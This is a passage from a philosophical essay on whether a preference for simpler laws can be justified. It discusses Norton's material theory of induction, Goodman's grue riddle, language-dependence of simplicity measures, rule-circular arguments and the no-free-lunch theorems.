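One assumption in curve fitting is that the data consist of true values disturbed by errors. Norton gives an example where this is false. He takes the proportion of whole numbers up to x that are prime, for x between 10 and 100. Four of the first ten numbers are prime, so the first value is 0.4. The curve y = 1/(log x − a) fits these values best when a = 0.41. But the data are exact and the curve only approximates them, so 0.41 merely summarises the values in this range. For the primes as a whole, the best value of a is 1.

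The scientist must also choose suitable variables. Suppose a signal's strength is 100 units at 1 metre from its source and 25 units at 2 metres. If a medium absorbs the signal, each further metre reduces its strength by the same factor, so a graph of the logarithm of strength against distance is a straight line. If the signal only spreads out, its strength is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and the graph is straight when she plots the logarithm of strength against the logarithm of distance. She can draw a straight line through her two measurements on either graph, but the first line predicts about 1.6 units at 4 metres and the second predicts 6.25. Preferring straight lines does not help her choose between these predictions, but knowing whether a medium absorbs the signal does.

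Finally, she needs an order in which to try the families of curves. Norton thinks the justification is clearest when each family corresponds to a physical process and she begins with the processes that are most likely or have the strongest effects.

### Fitting the orbit of a comet

Norton's example is how nineteenth-century astronomers found the orbit of a new comet from a few sightings. They did not begin with a straight line and work up through the polynomials. Newton's theory of gravitation implies that a body attracted only by the sun moves along an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, and one equation covers all three:

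r = L / (1 + e cos θ)

Here r is the comet's distance from the sun, θ is its angle from the point of closest approach, and L sets the size of the curve. The eccentricity, e, determines the curve's shape. It is 0 for a circle, between 0 and 1 for other ellipses, exactly 1 for a parabola, and more than 1 for a hyperbola.

Astronomers next used what they knew about comets. Most have an eccentricity close to 1, and people see them only when they are near the sun, where the three kinds of curve are hard to tell apart. For example, if a parabola and an ellipse of eccentricity 0.99 pass equally close to the sun, their distances from it differ by only 0.5% at 90 degrees from the closest point, and by about 6.5% at 150 degrees. Yet a comet on the ellipse turns back at 199 times its closest distance, while a comet on the parabola never returns.

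According to an 1861 book by the astronomer James Watson, astronomers first calculated a parabolic path for a comet and used it to predict where the comet would appear next. If later sightings didn't fit, they tried an ellipse, and if that failed too, a hyperbola. Each choice of curve implies a claim about the comet's energy. A comet on an ellipse has too little energy to escape the sun, one on a parabola has just enough, and one on a hyperbola has more than enough. Watson did not explain why the ellipse came before the hyperbola. Norton suggests that it was because comets on ellipses keep coming back, which gives people more chances to see them.

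Astronomers started with parabolas rather than circles because they knew that the comets they saw had very elongated orbits. A defender of Occam's razor might reply that the parabola came first because its eccentricity is fixed, so it has one constant fewer to fit than an ellipse. But a circle's eccentricity is also fixed, and a circle has even fewer constants because it has no closest point to locate.

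Longer observation shows that the planets depart slightly from perfect ellipses, and astronomers looked for a physical cause before they trusted a more complicated curve. They found that Neptune was the cause for Uranus, but they could find no such planet for Mercury, whose ellipse slowly rotates. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Jeffreys thought scientists would discard such a law on sight, but astronomers examined Hall's before rejecting it. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915, and a slowly rotating ellipse then became the first curve to try.

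Knowledge of causes can also justify very complicated curves. The American agency that predicts tides adds together 37 waves, and some estuaries need more than a hundred. Each wave has a cause. The main lunar wave has a period of about 12 hours 25 minutes, and the main solar wave has a period of 12 hours. A mathematician could fit any tidal record with a standard series of waves whose frequencies are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Norton found no serious attempt to do this in a century and a half of work on tides.

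These examples show that astronomers relied on facts about comets and tides, and that their choices don't match any obvious measure of simplicity. But the examples come from fields with a well-established theory. If someone knows nothing about where the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) came from, Norton's account gives them no reason to predict that y will be 4 rather than 10 when x is 4. Swinburne would find this absurd. Norton's supporters could reply that people always know something about where such points came from, even if only that textbooks often use straight lines.

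### Where the background facts come from

The main objection to Norton is that people learned the background facts by induction too. *John Norton* (2011), a blog review of his theory, describes the resulting regress. We expect samples of an element to have the same melting point because their atoms have the same structure. But we have examined only some atoms, so we need a further fact to justify that claim, then another to justify that fact, each more general than the last. If the series never ends, nothing in it seems to be justified. If it ends in the few facts that people have directly observed, these seem too limited to support any general claim.

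Norton at first thought that his theory easily escaped Hume's problem. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2022) says that this was too hasty, and credits the philosophers John Worrall and Tom Kelly with showing him this in 2008. His considered reply is that the objection assumes a hierarchy in which only less general facts may support more general ones. In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, Norton (2014) calls this assumption unsustainable. He thinks that in a mature science the facts support one another in many directions, as the stones of an arch do.

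Radiocarbon dating is one of his examples. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die. A physicist can estimate the age of a piece of old wood from the amount left in it if she knows how much it contained at first. Historians and archaeologists can date some of the same objects by their own methods. Researchers have used each set of dates to check and correct the other, and now that the two agree, each supports the other. This reasoning is circular, but the circularity is harmless because the dates might have failed to agree.

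Norton says such a structure starts when scientists adopt a hypothesis provisionally and use it to draw further conclusions. They must later find independent support for it. Astronomers could not measure most distances in the solar system directly, so they relied on hypotheses about how the planets are arranged. They never found the support that the early hypotheses needed, but they eventually found it for Copernicus's. Norton thinks two rival networks of mutually supporting claims are unlikely to remain equally well supported for long, because a small advantage for one gives its supporters more facts to use against the other. He thinks this happened in the dispute between dowsers and their critics.

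This is a good description of how scientists justify particular claims, and it answers the charge that a science without a foundation has no evidence for anything. It doesn't answer Hume, for the same reason that Quine's evolutionary account doesn't. We can imagine a rival network of claims in which carbon-14 starts to decay twice as fast tomorrow and other laws change to match. Its claims support one another as well as ours do, and it has passed the same checks, so neither network has gained the small advantage that Norton's argument needs. Chen would reject the rival because its laws are more complicated, but Norton cannot appeal to a general principle of that kind.

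Norton can say that our inductions are good if carbon-14 keeps decaying at the same rate. On his theory, only a truth about the subject can justify an induction, and someone who relies on a falsehood commits a fallacy, however well it fits with her other beliefs. He also distinguishes what supports what from what people are entitled to believe. But the truth about the decay rate includes its value tomorrow, so an induction can be good in Norton's sense even if the person making it has no way to tell before then. In the epilog to his earlier book, Norton adds that if his theory fails to stop the regress, it does no worse than any other account of induction, which is fair but leaves Hume's question open.

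### A factual basis

Wittgenstein considers only logical and psychological foundations for induction, but on Sober and Norton's view it can also rest on facts about the subject studied. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because the earth is rotating and nothing nearby could stop it. These facts aren't truths of logic, since the earth might not have rotated. They aren't facts about human minds either, and they would support the prediction even if people found some other course of events simpler or more natural. On this view, Wittgenstein was right that logic doesn't favour the simplest law, but wrong to infer that there are no grounds for believing a particular simple law will continue to hold.

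Wittgenstein could accept much of this, but he would add that we need laws of nature to claim that nothing will stop the earth tomorrow, and he regarded those laws as hypotheses. For Norton, the laws support the prediction if they are true, but Wittgenstein would say that nobody knows that they are true until tomorrow comes.

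## Whether simplicity depends on the language used

Jeffreys, Swinburne and Chen all use simplicity to choose between laws that fit the evidence equally well. Their advice helps only if one of the laws really is simpler. But we usually judge a law's simplicity by its written form, and the same law may be short in one language and long in another. If changing the language can change which of two laws is simpler, people who use different languages could follow the same advice and make opposite predictions. At most one of them would be right, so simplicity alone could not indicate truth.

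### Changing the variable

The line y = x and its cubic rival agree at x = 1, 2 and 3, but at x = 4 they give 4 and 10. Now define a new quantity:

z = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At each observed value of x the product is zero, so z equals y and the data are the same three points. But the cubic rival is now

z = x

and the old straight line is now

z = x − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

Someone who records z and prefers straight lines will predict that z is 4 at x = 4, which means that y is 10. We can make any other prediction the simple one by multiplying the product in the definition by a suitable constant.

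The objection that z is only y with an odd correction applies equally to y, since y = z + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). Anyone who knows x can calculate either quantity from the other, so neither contains more information.

The same thing happens with ordinary units. Suppose a van uses 5 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres when empty and 6.25 litres when carrying half a tonne. A straight line through these figures predicts 7.5 litres for a full tonne. In kilometres per litre, the same figures are 20 and 16. A straight line through those predicts 12 kilometres per litre for a full tonne, which is about 8.3 litres per 100 kilometres.

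Counting adjustable parameters does not help, because straight lines on a graph of y and straight lines on a graph of z have two parameters each. The count can also depend on notation. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, asks whether y = a/r² has one parameter while y = ab/r² has two. Sober suggested treating the product ab as one parameter, but Bonk objects that a and b may be the masses of two different bodies. He also points out that people judge sin x simpler than sin x + cos x without counting anything. But sin x + cos x equals √2 sin(x + 45°), a single wave, so this judgement may also depend on notation.

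Parsimony has a similar problem, because the number of kinds of thing that a theory posits depends on how we divide the world into kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If physicists discover a particle that is a new arrangement of known particles, they may or may not count it as a new kind. Sober gives an example from psychology. The theory that people ultimately want only their own good posits fewer types of ultimate desire than its rival, but more beliefs about how to satisfy those desires.

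### Goodman's new riddle of induction

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known argument of this sort in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He began with two observations of the same form. If a piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that all copper does, but if a man in this room is a third son, that is no evidence that all the men in the room are. Goodman wanted to know what distinguishes generalisations that are supported by their instances from those that are not.

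He then invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, any that are first examined in 2050 or later will be blue. They would not have to change colour, because they would have been blue all along.

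An obvious objection is that "grue" is defective because its definition mentions a date. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that inductions should use only purely qualitative words, which do not refer to particular times or places. Goodman answered by defining a companion word. A thing is "bleen" if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to mention a date to define our word "green". They would say that a thing is green if someone examines it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* concludes that no feature of the grammar or meaning of the two languages shows which words are fit for induction.

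The same symmetry applies to simplicity. In English, "all emeralds are green" is shorter than any statement of its rival that uses only "green" and "blue", but in the other language "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter statement. Someone who looks only at length will predict green emeralds in one language and blue emeralds in the other. The variable z plays the same role for curves as "grue" does for colours, and philosophers have discussed this connection since at least Priest's *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976).

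### Goodman's answer: the history of a word

Goodman proposed that we choose between words by their history. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", which means that people have used it, or another word for the same things, much more often to extend generalisations to new cases. When two hypotheses conflict and have the same record, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible, or fit to extend to new cases, if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and cases left to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it has been overridden.

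Goodman's rule describes quite well what people do with emeralds. In the van example, drivers have long used both litres per 100 kilometres and kilometres per litre, so neither prediction overrides the other. Goodman calls such hypotheses nonprojectible, and his rule does not determine which to believe.

The main difficulty is that entrenchment depends on what people have said. If people had always used "grue", the same rule would lead them to expect blue emeralds after 2050. Like Hume, Goodman described how people make inductions. He did not try to show that our words are the right ones, and he thought nobody could justify induction in the way Hume's critics wanted. His answer does little to help someone who wants to oppose Wittgenstein, because it bases the preference for "all emeralds are green" on human practice.

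Bonk offers a version for curves that relies on success instead of use. He thinks scientists regard a family of functions as simple if it has often worked well. Straight lines have worked in every quantitative science, and sine waves seem simple to electrical engineers because they have described so many oscillations. Astronomers may have kept using circles for the same reason. If nature had been different, some family that now looks complicated would look simple. On this account, someone who prefers a simple family is relying on its past success, so simplicity provides only ordinary inductive evidence.

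This is a plausible account of how scientists come to find a function simple, and it explains better than Goodman's why they should care about simplicity. But scientists need a language to count the successes. Every past success of a straight line was also a success of a curve that follows the line until 2050 and then bends, so we can't tell from the record which family of functions to credit.

### Natural properties

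If the history of our words doesn't justify using them, perhaps facts about the world do. In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) lists unnaturalness as one possible problem with "grue". The philosopher David Lewis, who developed this idea in the 1980s, held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words people have for them, and that things that share a natural property really resemble each other. Two electrons, for example, are alike in having the same charge. A green emerald found in 2049 and a blue one found in 2051 would both be grue but differ in colour.

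Lewis counted basic physical properties such as mass and charge as perfectly natural. He thought other properties were less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the basic ones. Green is presumably more natural than grue, because a definition of grue has to cover green, blue and a date. Someone who accepts this can say we should measure a law's simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties.

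But we need a reason to think that our own words refer to natural properties. Physicists discovered mass and charge by induction, using the words they already had. If they had always used date-dependent versions of those words, the same experiments would have led them to put date-dependent properties on their list. Lewis's partial answer was that we should interpret people as having natural properties in mind unless there is evidence against it, so someone who says "green" probably means green and not grue. This gives us some reason to think that our words have natural meanings, but no reason to expect unexamined emeralds to share the natural properties of the examined ones.

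Even if we knew we had the right language, we would still need a reason to think that shorter laws in it are more probable. Suppose x is time and y is distance, and both are perfectly natural, but z is not. Then y = x is the shorter law in the right language. But it doesn't follow that the distance at x = 4 is more likely to be 4 than 10, because natural properties can obey complicated laws. A defender also needs a principle like Swinburne's or Chen's, which gives shorter laws a higher probability. Natural properties would settle which laws count as shorter, but they would not show that the principle is true.

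### Languages that are simpler in themselves

A third proposal is that some languages are objectively simpler than others, so we should state laws in the simplest language. We would then need to measure how simple a language is. Counting basic words doesn't distinguish "green" and "blue" from "grue" and "bleen", since there are two of each. We could count the words needed to explain a language, but the count would depend on the language of the explanation. Explaining "grue" in English takes a long sentence, and so does explaining "green" to someone who speaks only of grue and bleen. Rathmanner and Hutter had the same difficulty in identifying natural computers.

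The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell (2000), in *Simplicity*, judges a theory's simplicity by what it claims about the world, so he avoids having to rank languages. He accepts that a change of terminology can always make a simple theory look complex. In his view, fundamental physics as a whole is simpler the closer it comes to describing a universe with one unified pattern of change, and renaming the variables does not affect this.

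Maxwell is right that notation shouldn't matter, but people who use different concepts may also disagree about whether a pattern is unified. Under Chen's law, force equals mass times acceleration at first, and later equals one-seventh of the fifth power of that product. Most physicists would see two patterns here. But someone could define a quantity "schforce" that equals force until the change, and the fifth root of seven times the force afterwards. Schforce always equals mass times acceleration, so someone who used that concept would see a single pattern. Maxwell needs a reason to count sameness of force and not sameness of schforce. His measure also applies to fundamental physics as a whole, so it does not rank the curves through three points.

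### How two formal measures respond to re-description

Kolmogorov complexity and capacity are both exact measures, and a change of language affects them differently.

Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant when we move from one universal computer to another. The three-point case gives a small example of such a constant. We can translate a law from the y language into the z language by replacing y with z + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). This adds 16 symbols if the law mentions y once, and the reverse translation also adds 16. Translation can therefore lengthen the shorter of two such laws by at most 16 symbols and shorten the longer one by at most 16, so a law that is more than 32 symbols shorter than another in the first language is also shorter in the second.

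This means that this particular change of language can't reverse large differences in length. But the line and its rival differ by no more than 16 symbols, and the change does reverse their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the statistical approach to simplicity can partly answer the objection that simplicity depends on language, because for some measures the choice of language matters less as descriptions get longer. This helps little in choosing between two short equations. Sterkenburg points out that for any hypothesis that is simple in one language, we can design another language in which it is complex.

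Capacity depends less on the language used, because it is determined only by which labellings a class can produce. If we redraw the half-planes from a graph of y on a graph of z, their edges become curved, but they still divide the same points in the same ways, so their VC dimension is still 3.

However, the half-planes on a graph of z also have a VC dimension of 3.

| Measure | The line y = x, or straight boundaries on a graph of y | The cubic rival, or straight boundaries on a graph of z |
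|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the law, written with y | 3 | 19 |
| Symbols in the law, written with z | 19 | 3 |
| VC dimension of the class, in either language | 3 | 3 |

Which of the two laws has the shorter description depends on the language. Capacity does not depend on the language here, but it does not rank the laws, because the person who records y and the person who records z can each choose a class with the same capacity and have equally strong guarantees.

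They can even agree on the largest class they are willing to consider. If y is a polynomial in x of degree three or less, so is z, and vice versa, because the two variables differ by a fixed cubic. But they still have to decide which part of this class comes first. One person starts with the straight lines for y, and the other starts with the straight lines for z. Each finds a line that fits perfectly, but the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 10. Capacity gives no reason to prefer either way of dividing the class. Kelly's definition of simplicity has a similar limitation. It doesn't depend on notation, but it does depend on which question the scientist asks, and asking which terms the law for y contains is different from asking which terms the law for z contains.

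The division matters less as data accumulate. If the true law is y = x and the measurements keep coming from the same range of x, the person who started with z will soon find that her straight lines fit badly, move on to the cubics, and end up close to the right curve. But this does not help her make predictions for values of x outside that range.

Sterkenburg adds that capacity can depend on language when we redescribe the cases themselves. The grue example shows that the theory's assumption of an unchanging distribution can also depend on language. Suppose we have examined many emeralds before 2050, all of them green, and assume that future emeralds come from the same distribution. If we label emeralds "green" or "blue", the assumption implies that nearly all of the later ones will be green. If we label them "grue" or "bleen", it implies that nearly all of the later ones will be grue, and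 therefore blue. The two assumptions have the same form but contradict each other, so we have to choose the labels before we can use the theory to draw any conclusions about emeralds after 2050.

### What would settle the dispute

No measure of simplicity can rank individual curves and also stay the same under every change of variable. For any two curves y = f(x) and y = g(x), define z = y − f(x) + g(x). The first curve then becomes z = g(x), which has the same form as the second curve had in y. A measure that gives a curve the same score whether it is written in y or z must therefore give f and g the same score. Since f and g could be any curves, it must give every curve the same score.

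Defenders of simplicity therefore have to rule out some changes of language. They would win the general dispute by showing, without relying on induction or simplicity, that variables like z and words like "grue" are unsuitable for stating laws. They would also win by showing that every suitable language ranks the rival laws in the same order, but that would require an independent test of suitability. Nobody has produced either argument in a form that most philosophers accept.

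Norton (2004) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that we don't need a general argument of this kind. The symmetry between "green" and "grue" holds only if we ignore everything else we know. Gems of one type generally share physical properties, including colour, but not properties like grue. This supports an induction about green emeralds but not one about grue emeralds.

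An opponent could redescribe that fact too, and continue until she had redescribed all of science. Norton replies that she would then probably have a second description of the same facts, not a rival theory. In his example, which ignores gravity, every length and duration doubles overnight and every mass halves. An emerald that reflected green light at 550 terahertz would then reflect infrared light at 275. But clocks, prisms and all other instruments would change correspondingly, so nobody could detect the difference. Norton thinks the two descriptions differ only in the way that measurements in inches and centimetres do.

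This is persuasive for a redescription that extends to everything. But it does not resolve the disagreement between someone who expects a meter to read 4 and someone who expects it to read 10, because they can look at the meter and find that at least one of them is wrong. Norton accepts that such disagreements remain, and that we know the fact about gems only through further inductions. He says these belong to Hume's old problem and not to a new one about language. If he is right, Goodman's riddle defeats only methods that judge a hypothesis by its form and ignore the facts, such as choosing the law with the shortest statement.

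Facts can settle particular cases. According to *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, a preference for short descriptions is a good guide only when the way of describing things suits the facts. The friction of the van's tyres rises roughly in proportion to the total weight, and the engine burns more fuel per kilometre to overcome it. An engineer who knows this will draw her straight line on the graph of litres per 100 kilometres and predict 7.5 litres for a full tonne.

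## Whether the preference can be defended without circularity

People learned by induction how tyres and engines behave, so an engineer who relies on those facts still has to answer Hume. A defender of simplicity might appeal instead to the past success of the preference itself. Scientists have preferred simple laws for centuries, and many of those laws have predicted very well. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, has a single constant, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. If the preference has worked so often, it seems reasonable to expect it to keep working.

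### The record of simple theories

The argument that simple laws will predict well because they have done so in the past is itself an induction. It also assumes the preference for simplicity it is meant to support, just as Hume argued that defenses of induction from experience assume the uniformity of nature. Even if simple laws have always predicted well, that record fits both the hypothesis that simple laws predict well and the hypothesis that they do so until 2050 and complicated ones do so afterwards. Anyone who rejects the second hypothesis because it is more complicated is already relying on Occam's razor.

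The record of simple laws may also be worse than it looks, because textbooks mostly contain the laws that survived. In the 1770s astronomers were interested in a simple rule for the planets' distances from the sun. It starts with the sequence 0, 3, 6, 12 and so on, doubling each time after the 3, then adds 4 to each number and divides by 10. In units of the earth's distance, the results match the six planets then known to within about 5%, although no known planet was at 2.8. The rule gives 19.6 for the next planet, and when William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance was 19.2. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the asteroid Ceres in the gap at 2.8. But the rule gives 38.8 for Neptune, which is really at about 30. Few people outside astronomy now remember the rule, and simple conjectures that failed too quickly to be published have been forgotten entirely.

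Forgetting failures matters most when scientists try one kind of law more often than another. Suppose they test 1,000 simple laws and 50 complicated ones, and 2% of each kind survive. Textbooks will then contain 20 simple laws and one complicated law, even though both kinds were equally likely to survive. To find out whether simplicity is a sign of truth, we would need to know how many simple laws people tried, and nobody has kept count.

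Many of the simple theories that survived testing were later replaced by more complicated ones. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature using one constant that is the same for every gas. It fails at high pressures, and in 1873 the physicist Johannes van der Waals replaced it with an equation that adds two constants specific to each gas. The ideal gas law still predicts well at ordinary pressures, as a defender of simplicity can fairly reply. But a chemist also needs to know where the law stops working, and she can't learn that from its simplicity.

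Scientists and philosophers now disagree about whether the record favours simplicity at all. In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Winsberg argues that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories. He points to machine-learning systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) reach the more moderate conclusion that neither of two kinds of parsimony is a universal guide to good models. A model can be parsimonious by having few components, such as causes or variables, or by being inflexible, meaning that it can fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, is parsimonious only in the second sense, because it has many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

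On this account, whether a simplifying assumption helps or harms prediction depends on whether it is correct. A researcher who assumes that an untested drug does nothing will usually be right if most such drugs do nothing. But she will probably be wrong if she assumes that aspirin has no side effects, because it is known to affect the body in many ways. Leaving out a variable can even reverse a result. In a model of LEGO prices, sets for older children may appear to cost more than sets for younger children, less, or the same, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces.

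The successes that Dubova and colleagues collect are mixed too. They found little evidence that complex models beat simple ones at predicting whether offenders will reoffend, but complex models have improved climate forecasts. They also describe how psychologists began with a simple model of quick decisions and gradually added processes to it. Starting there made sense because the model could have grown in many directions, and only data could show which one to take. This is a reason to try simple models first, as Popper advised, and it doesn't require believing them. At most, the record supports separate claims about separate fields, as Sober would expect.

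### Arguments that use the rule they defend

Some philosophers accept that the appeal to past success is an induction but deny that this makes it worthless. Henderson explains their case by distinguishing two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion, or something that presupposes it, among its premises. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable, without stating this as a premise.

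Take the rule R: if most observed Fs have been Gs, infer that most Fs are Gs. The following argument for R is rule-circular:

1. Most inferences that followed R have been successful.
2. Therefore, most inferences that follow R are successful.

The premise is only about the past, so someone can accept it without believing that R is reliable. But she has to use R to infer the conclusion from it.

Max Black defended arguments of this kind in the 1950s, arguing that a rule is not a premise, so the conclusion is not hidden among the premises. In 1984 James van Cleve added a reason that depends on externalism, the view that facts a believer doesn't know about can justify her belief. If R is in fact reliable, then someone who applies it to justified premises reaches a justified conclusion, even if she has never thought about R. She can therefore use R to learn that R is reliable, much as a child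 can learn about the world by looking before she knows anything about eyes.

Others say that the most we can expect of a basic form of reasoning is that it supports itself, and they point out that deduction is in the same position. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that p is true and that p implies q, but refuses to conclude q. Achilles persuades him to accept another premise, that if p is true and p implies q, then q is true. The tortoise still refuses to conclude q, and adding more premises of the same sort doesn't help. Nobody can argue the tortoise into using a rule of deduction, but most people don't trust deduction any less because of that.

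However, bad rules can also be defended by arguments that use them. Henderson describes a counter-inductive rule: if most observed As are Bs, infer that it is not the case that most As are Bs. Most counter-inductive arguments have failed, so by this rule it is not the case that most of them fail, and therefore many succeed. This argument has a true premise and uses the rule it defends, just as the argument for R does.

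The same trick works for simplicity. Suppose someone always picks a complicated law when a simple one would fit, and nearly all her predictions have been wrong. She might conclude that her method always fails, or that it fails up to today and succeeds from tomorrow. Both hypotheses fit her record, but the second is more complicated, so by her own method she chooses it and expects her predictions to start succeeding.

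Induction differs from counter-induction in that it supports its own continued use only if it has mostly succeeded, while counter-induction does so only if it has mostly failed. If induction had a bad record, we would use it to predict that it will keep failing. Most people will regard this difference as a strong point in favour of induction because they expect past success to continue, but a counter-inductivist expects the opposite.

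The philosopher David Papineau, who also defends rule-circular arguments, concedes that they can't persuade a counter-inductivist or a sceptic. He says the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It checks whether people's beliefs about induction are consistent with their use of it. The check still has some value, because a preference for simplicity could fail it. If biologists found that the simplest hypotheses in their field had usually been wrong, the simplest account of that record would give them a reason not to use the razor. Van Cleve's argument doesn't add much for someone who doubts the razor, because it shows only that people who rely on simplicity are justified if simplicity is reliable. If complicated laws started to predict better tomorrow, the reliable rule would be to prefer those laws instead.

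David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster tried to avoid the circle by relying on inference to the best explanation rather than induction. If a coin keeps landing heads, a bias in the coin explains this better than chance does. Similarly, they argued, the best explanation of a long regularity is a law of nature, and a law also covers unobserved cases. But a law that applied only to the times and places observed so far would explain the observations equally well. Foster replied that a law restricted to one period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times. This is very close to saying that it is less simple, so his argument assumes the kind of preference it was supposed to justify.

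### A theorem that seems to make all methods equal

In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, that seem to show that no learning method is better than any other. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain them using bowls of oatmeal.

In a smaller version of their example, each bowl is hot or cold and bright or dull in colour, which makes four kinds. Someone has tried both cold kinds and found them tasty, but she has never tried a hot one. Each of the two hot kinds may or may not be tasty, so there are four possibilities. We can compare three methods of prediction that fit what she has tasted. The first predicts that every bowl is tasty, the second that only cold bowls are, and the third that every bowl except the hot dull kind is.

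| What the hot bowls are really like | Errors if she predicts "all tasty" | Errors if she predicts "only cold ones tasty" | Errors if she predicts "all but hot dull ones tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the bright kind tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the dull kind tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

Any other method has the same average. Each hot kind is tasty in two of the four possibilities, so any prediction about it is right in half of them. "All tasty" is the simplest of the three rules, but its simplicity doesn't raise its average.

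The result also holds for someone who predicts one day at a time. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of tasty and nasty breakfasts, and 128 methods for predicting each day from the days before. Each method makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two mistakes on three others, and three mistakes on the last.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite number of possible inputs and to cases in which the labels are partly random. Choose any learning method and any number of training cases smaller than the number of possible inputs. Count errors only on inputs that were not in the training data, and average uniformly over every way in which the labels might depend on the inputs. Then

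average expected error on unseen inputs = 1/2

Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". He included a perverse version of cross-validation that keeps whichever hypothesis does worst.

### What the uniform average assumes

The averages in the table are equal because each row counts the same. Wittgenstein's truth tables in the *Tractatus* also give each row equal weight, which is why a million sunrises left the probability of the next one at one half. Equal weighting is a strong assumption. If there are 1,000 kinds of bowl, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label them, and nearly all of these look like the results of coin tosses. In 1995 Bharat Rao and colleagues pointed out that equal weights describe a universe in which nobody can learn anything, because each unseen case has an even chance of either label whatever the evidence. So the theorem shows that all methods do equally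 well where learning is impossible.

Schurz makes the same criticism of someone who gives equal probability to all sequences of a given length and extends this to infinite sequences. This person is not open-minded, because she has to be certain in advance that no computer program could print the sequence she is observing.

Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers unequal weights has to justify them. He added that, of all possible ways of weighting the rows, as many favour one method as favour its rival. But this argument counts the weightings equally, and that choice also needs justifying. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert's critics gave in too quickly by proposing that the real world has a more favourable distribution, which they then had to defend. In their view, Wolpert needed to justify his uniform average and never did. They also doubt that it makes sense to talk of the physical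 chance of a whole learning situation, as though something had picked our world at random.

The theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good, but a sceptic doesn't need that claim. For every fixed method of getting from data to predictions, there is a possible situation in which it does badly and another method does well. This weaker result requires no averaging. If neither kind of hot bowl is tasty, "all tasty" gets both wrong and "only cold ones tasty" gets both right. Putnam's argument about computable predictors gives a similar result. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, something that makes it favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. A preference for simplicity is one such bias, and logic alone can't rule out the situations in which it fails.

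### Justification relative to a hypothesis class

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard methods are not fixed in this way. Such a method needs two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that a person has chosen. Minimising training error is one example. Until someone supplies a class, the method makes no predictions, so it makes no sense to ask whether the world suits it. We can ask how well it does with the class it has been given, and here there is a guarantee. With k hypotheses and n training cases drawn independently from an unchanging distribution,

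expected true error ≤ lowest true error in the class + √(ln k / 2n)

For 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 cases, the last term is about 0.06. Suppose the best hypothesis in the class is wrong about 10% of new cases and the worst is wrong about 90%. Someone who minimises training error can expect to be wrong about at most 16% of new cases. Someone who maximises it will get close to the worst hypothesis and can expect to be wrong about at least 84%. So the two methods are not equally justified, whichever class the person chose.

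This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. If coin tosses determine the labels of a very large number of inputs, nearly every hypothesis in a small class will get about half of them wrong. The guarantee still holds, but the best and worst hypotheses have almost the same error, so choosing well between them barely reduces it.

The choice of hypothesis class remains unjustified. Sterkenburg says elsewhere that no class has an absolute justification, because every class does badly in some situations. The assumption of an unchanging distribution needs a justification too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge both points. They say that if we keep asking for assumptions to be justified, we soon reach beliefs that did not come from machine learning, and then we face Hume's original problem.

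Some philosophers think the problem looks different when we consider assumptions one at a time. Sober accused Hume of a fallacy. Every induction needs some assumption about the world, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. If inductions rest on different assumptions, we can defend one assumption by using another, which leads to a regress instead of a circle. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling because no single enormous assumption supports everything. That seems fair as a description of scientific practice, but as Norton's critics argued, a regress can leave every assumption in it without support.

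This guarantee, like the others in statistical learning theory, is stronger for smaller classes of hypotheses, whether or not the hypotheses are simple. It is exactly the same for a class that contains "all tasty" as for an equally small one that contains "only cold ones tasty".

### Strawson's answer

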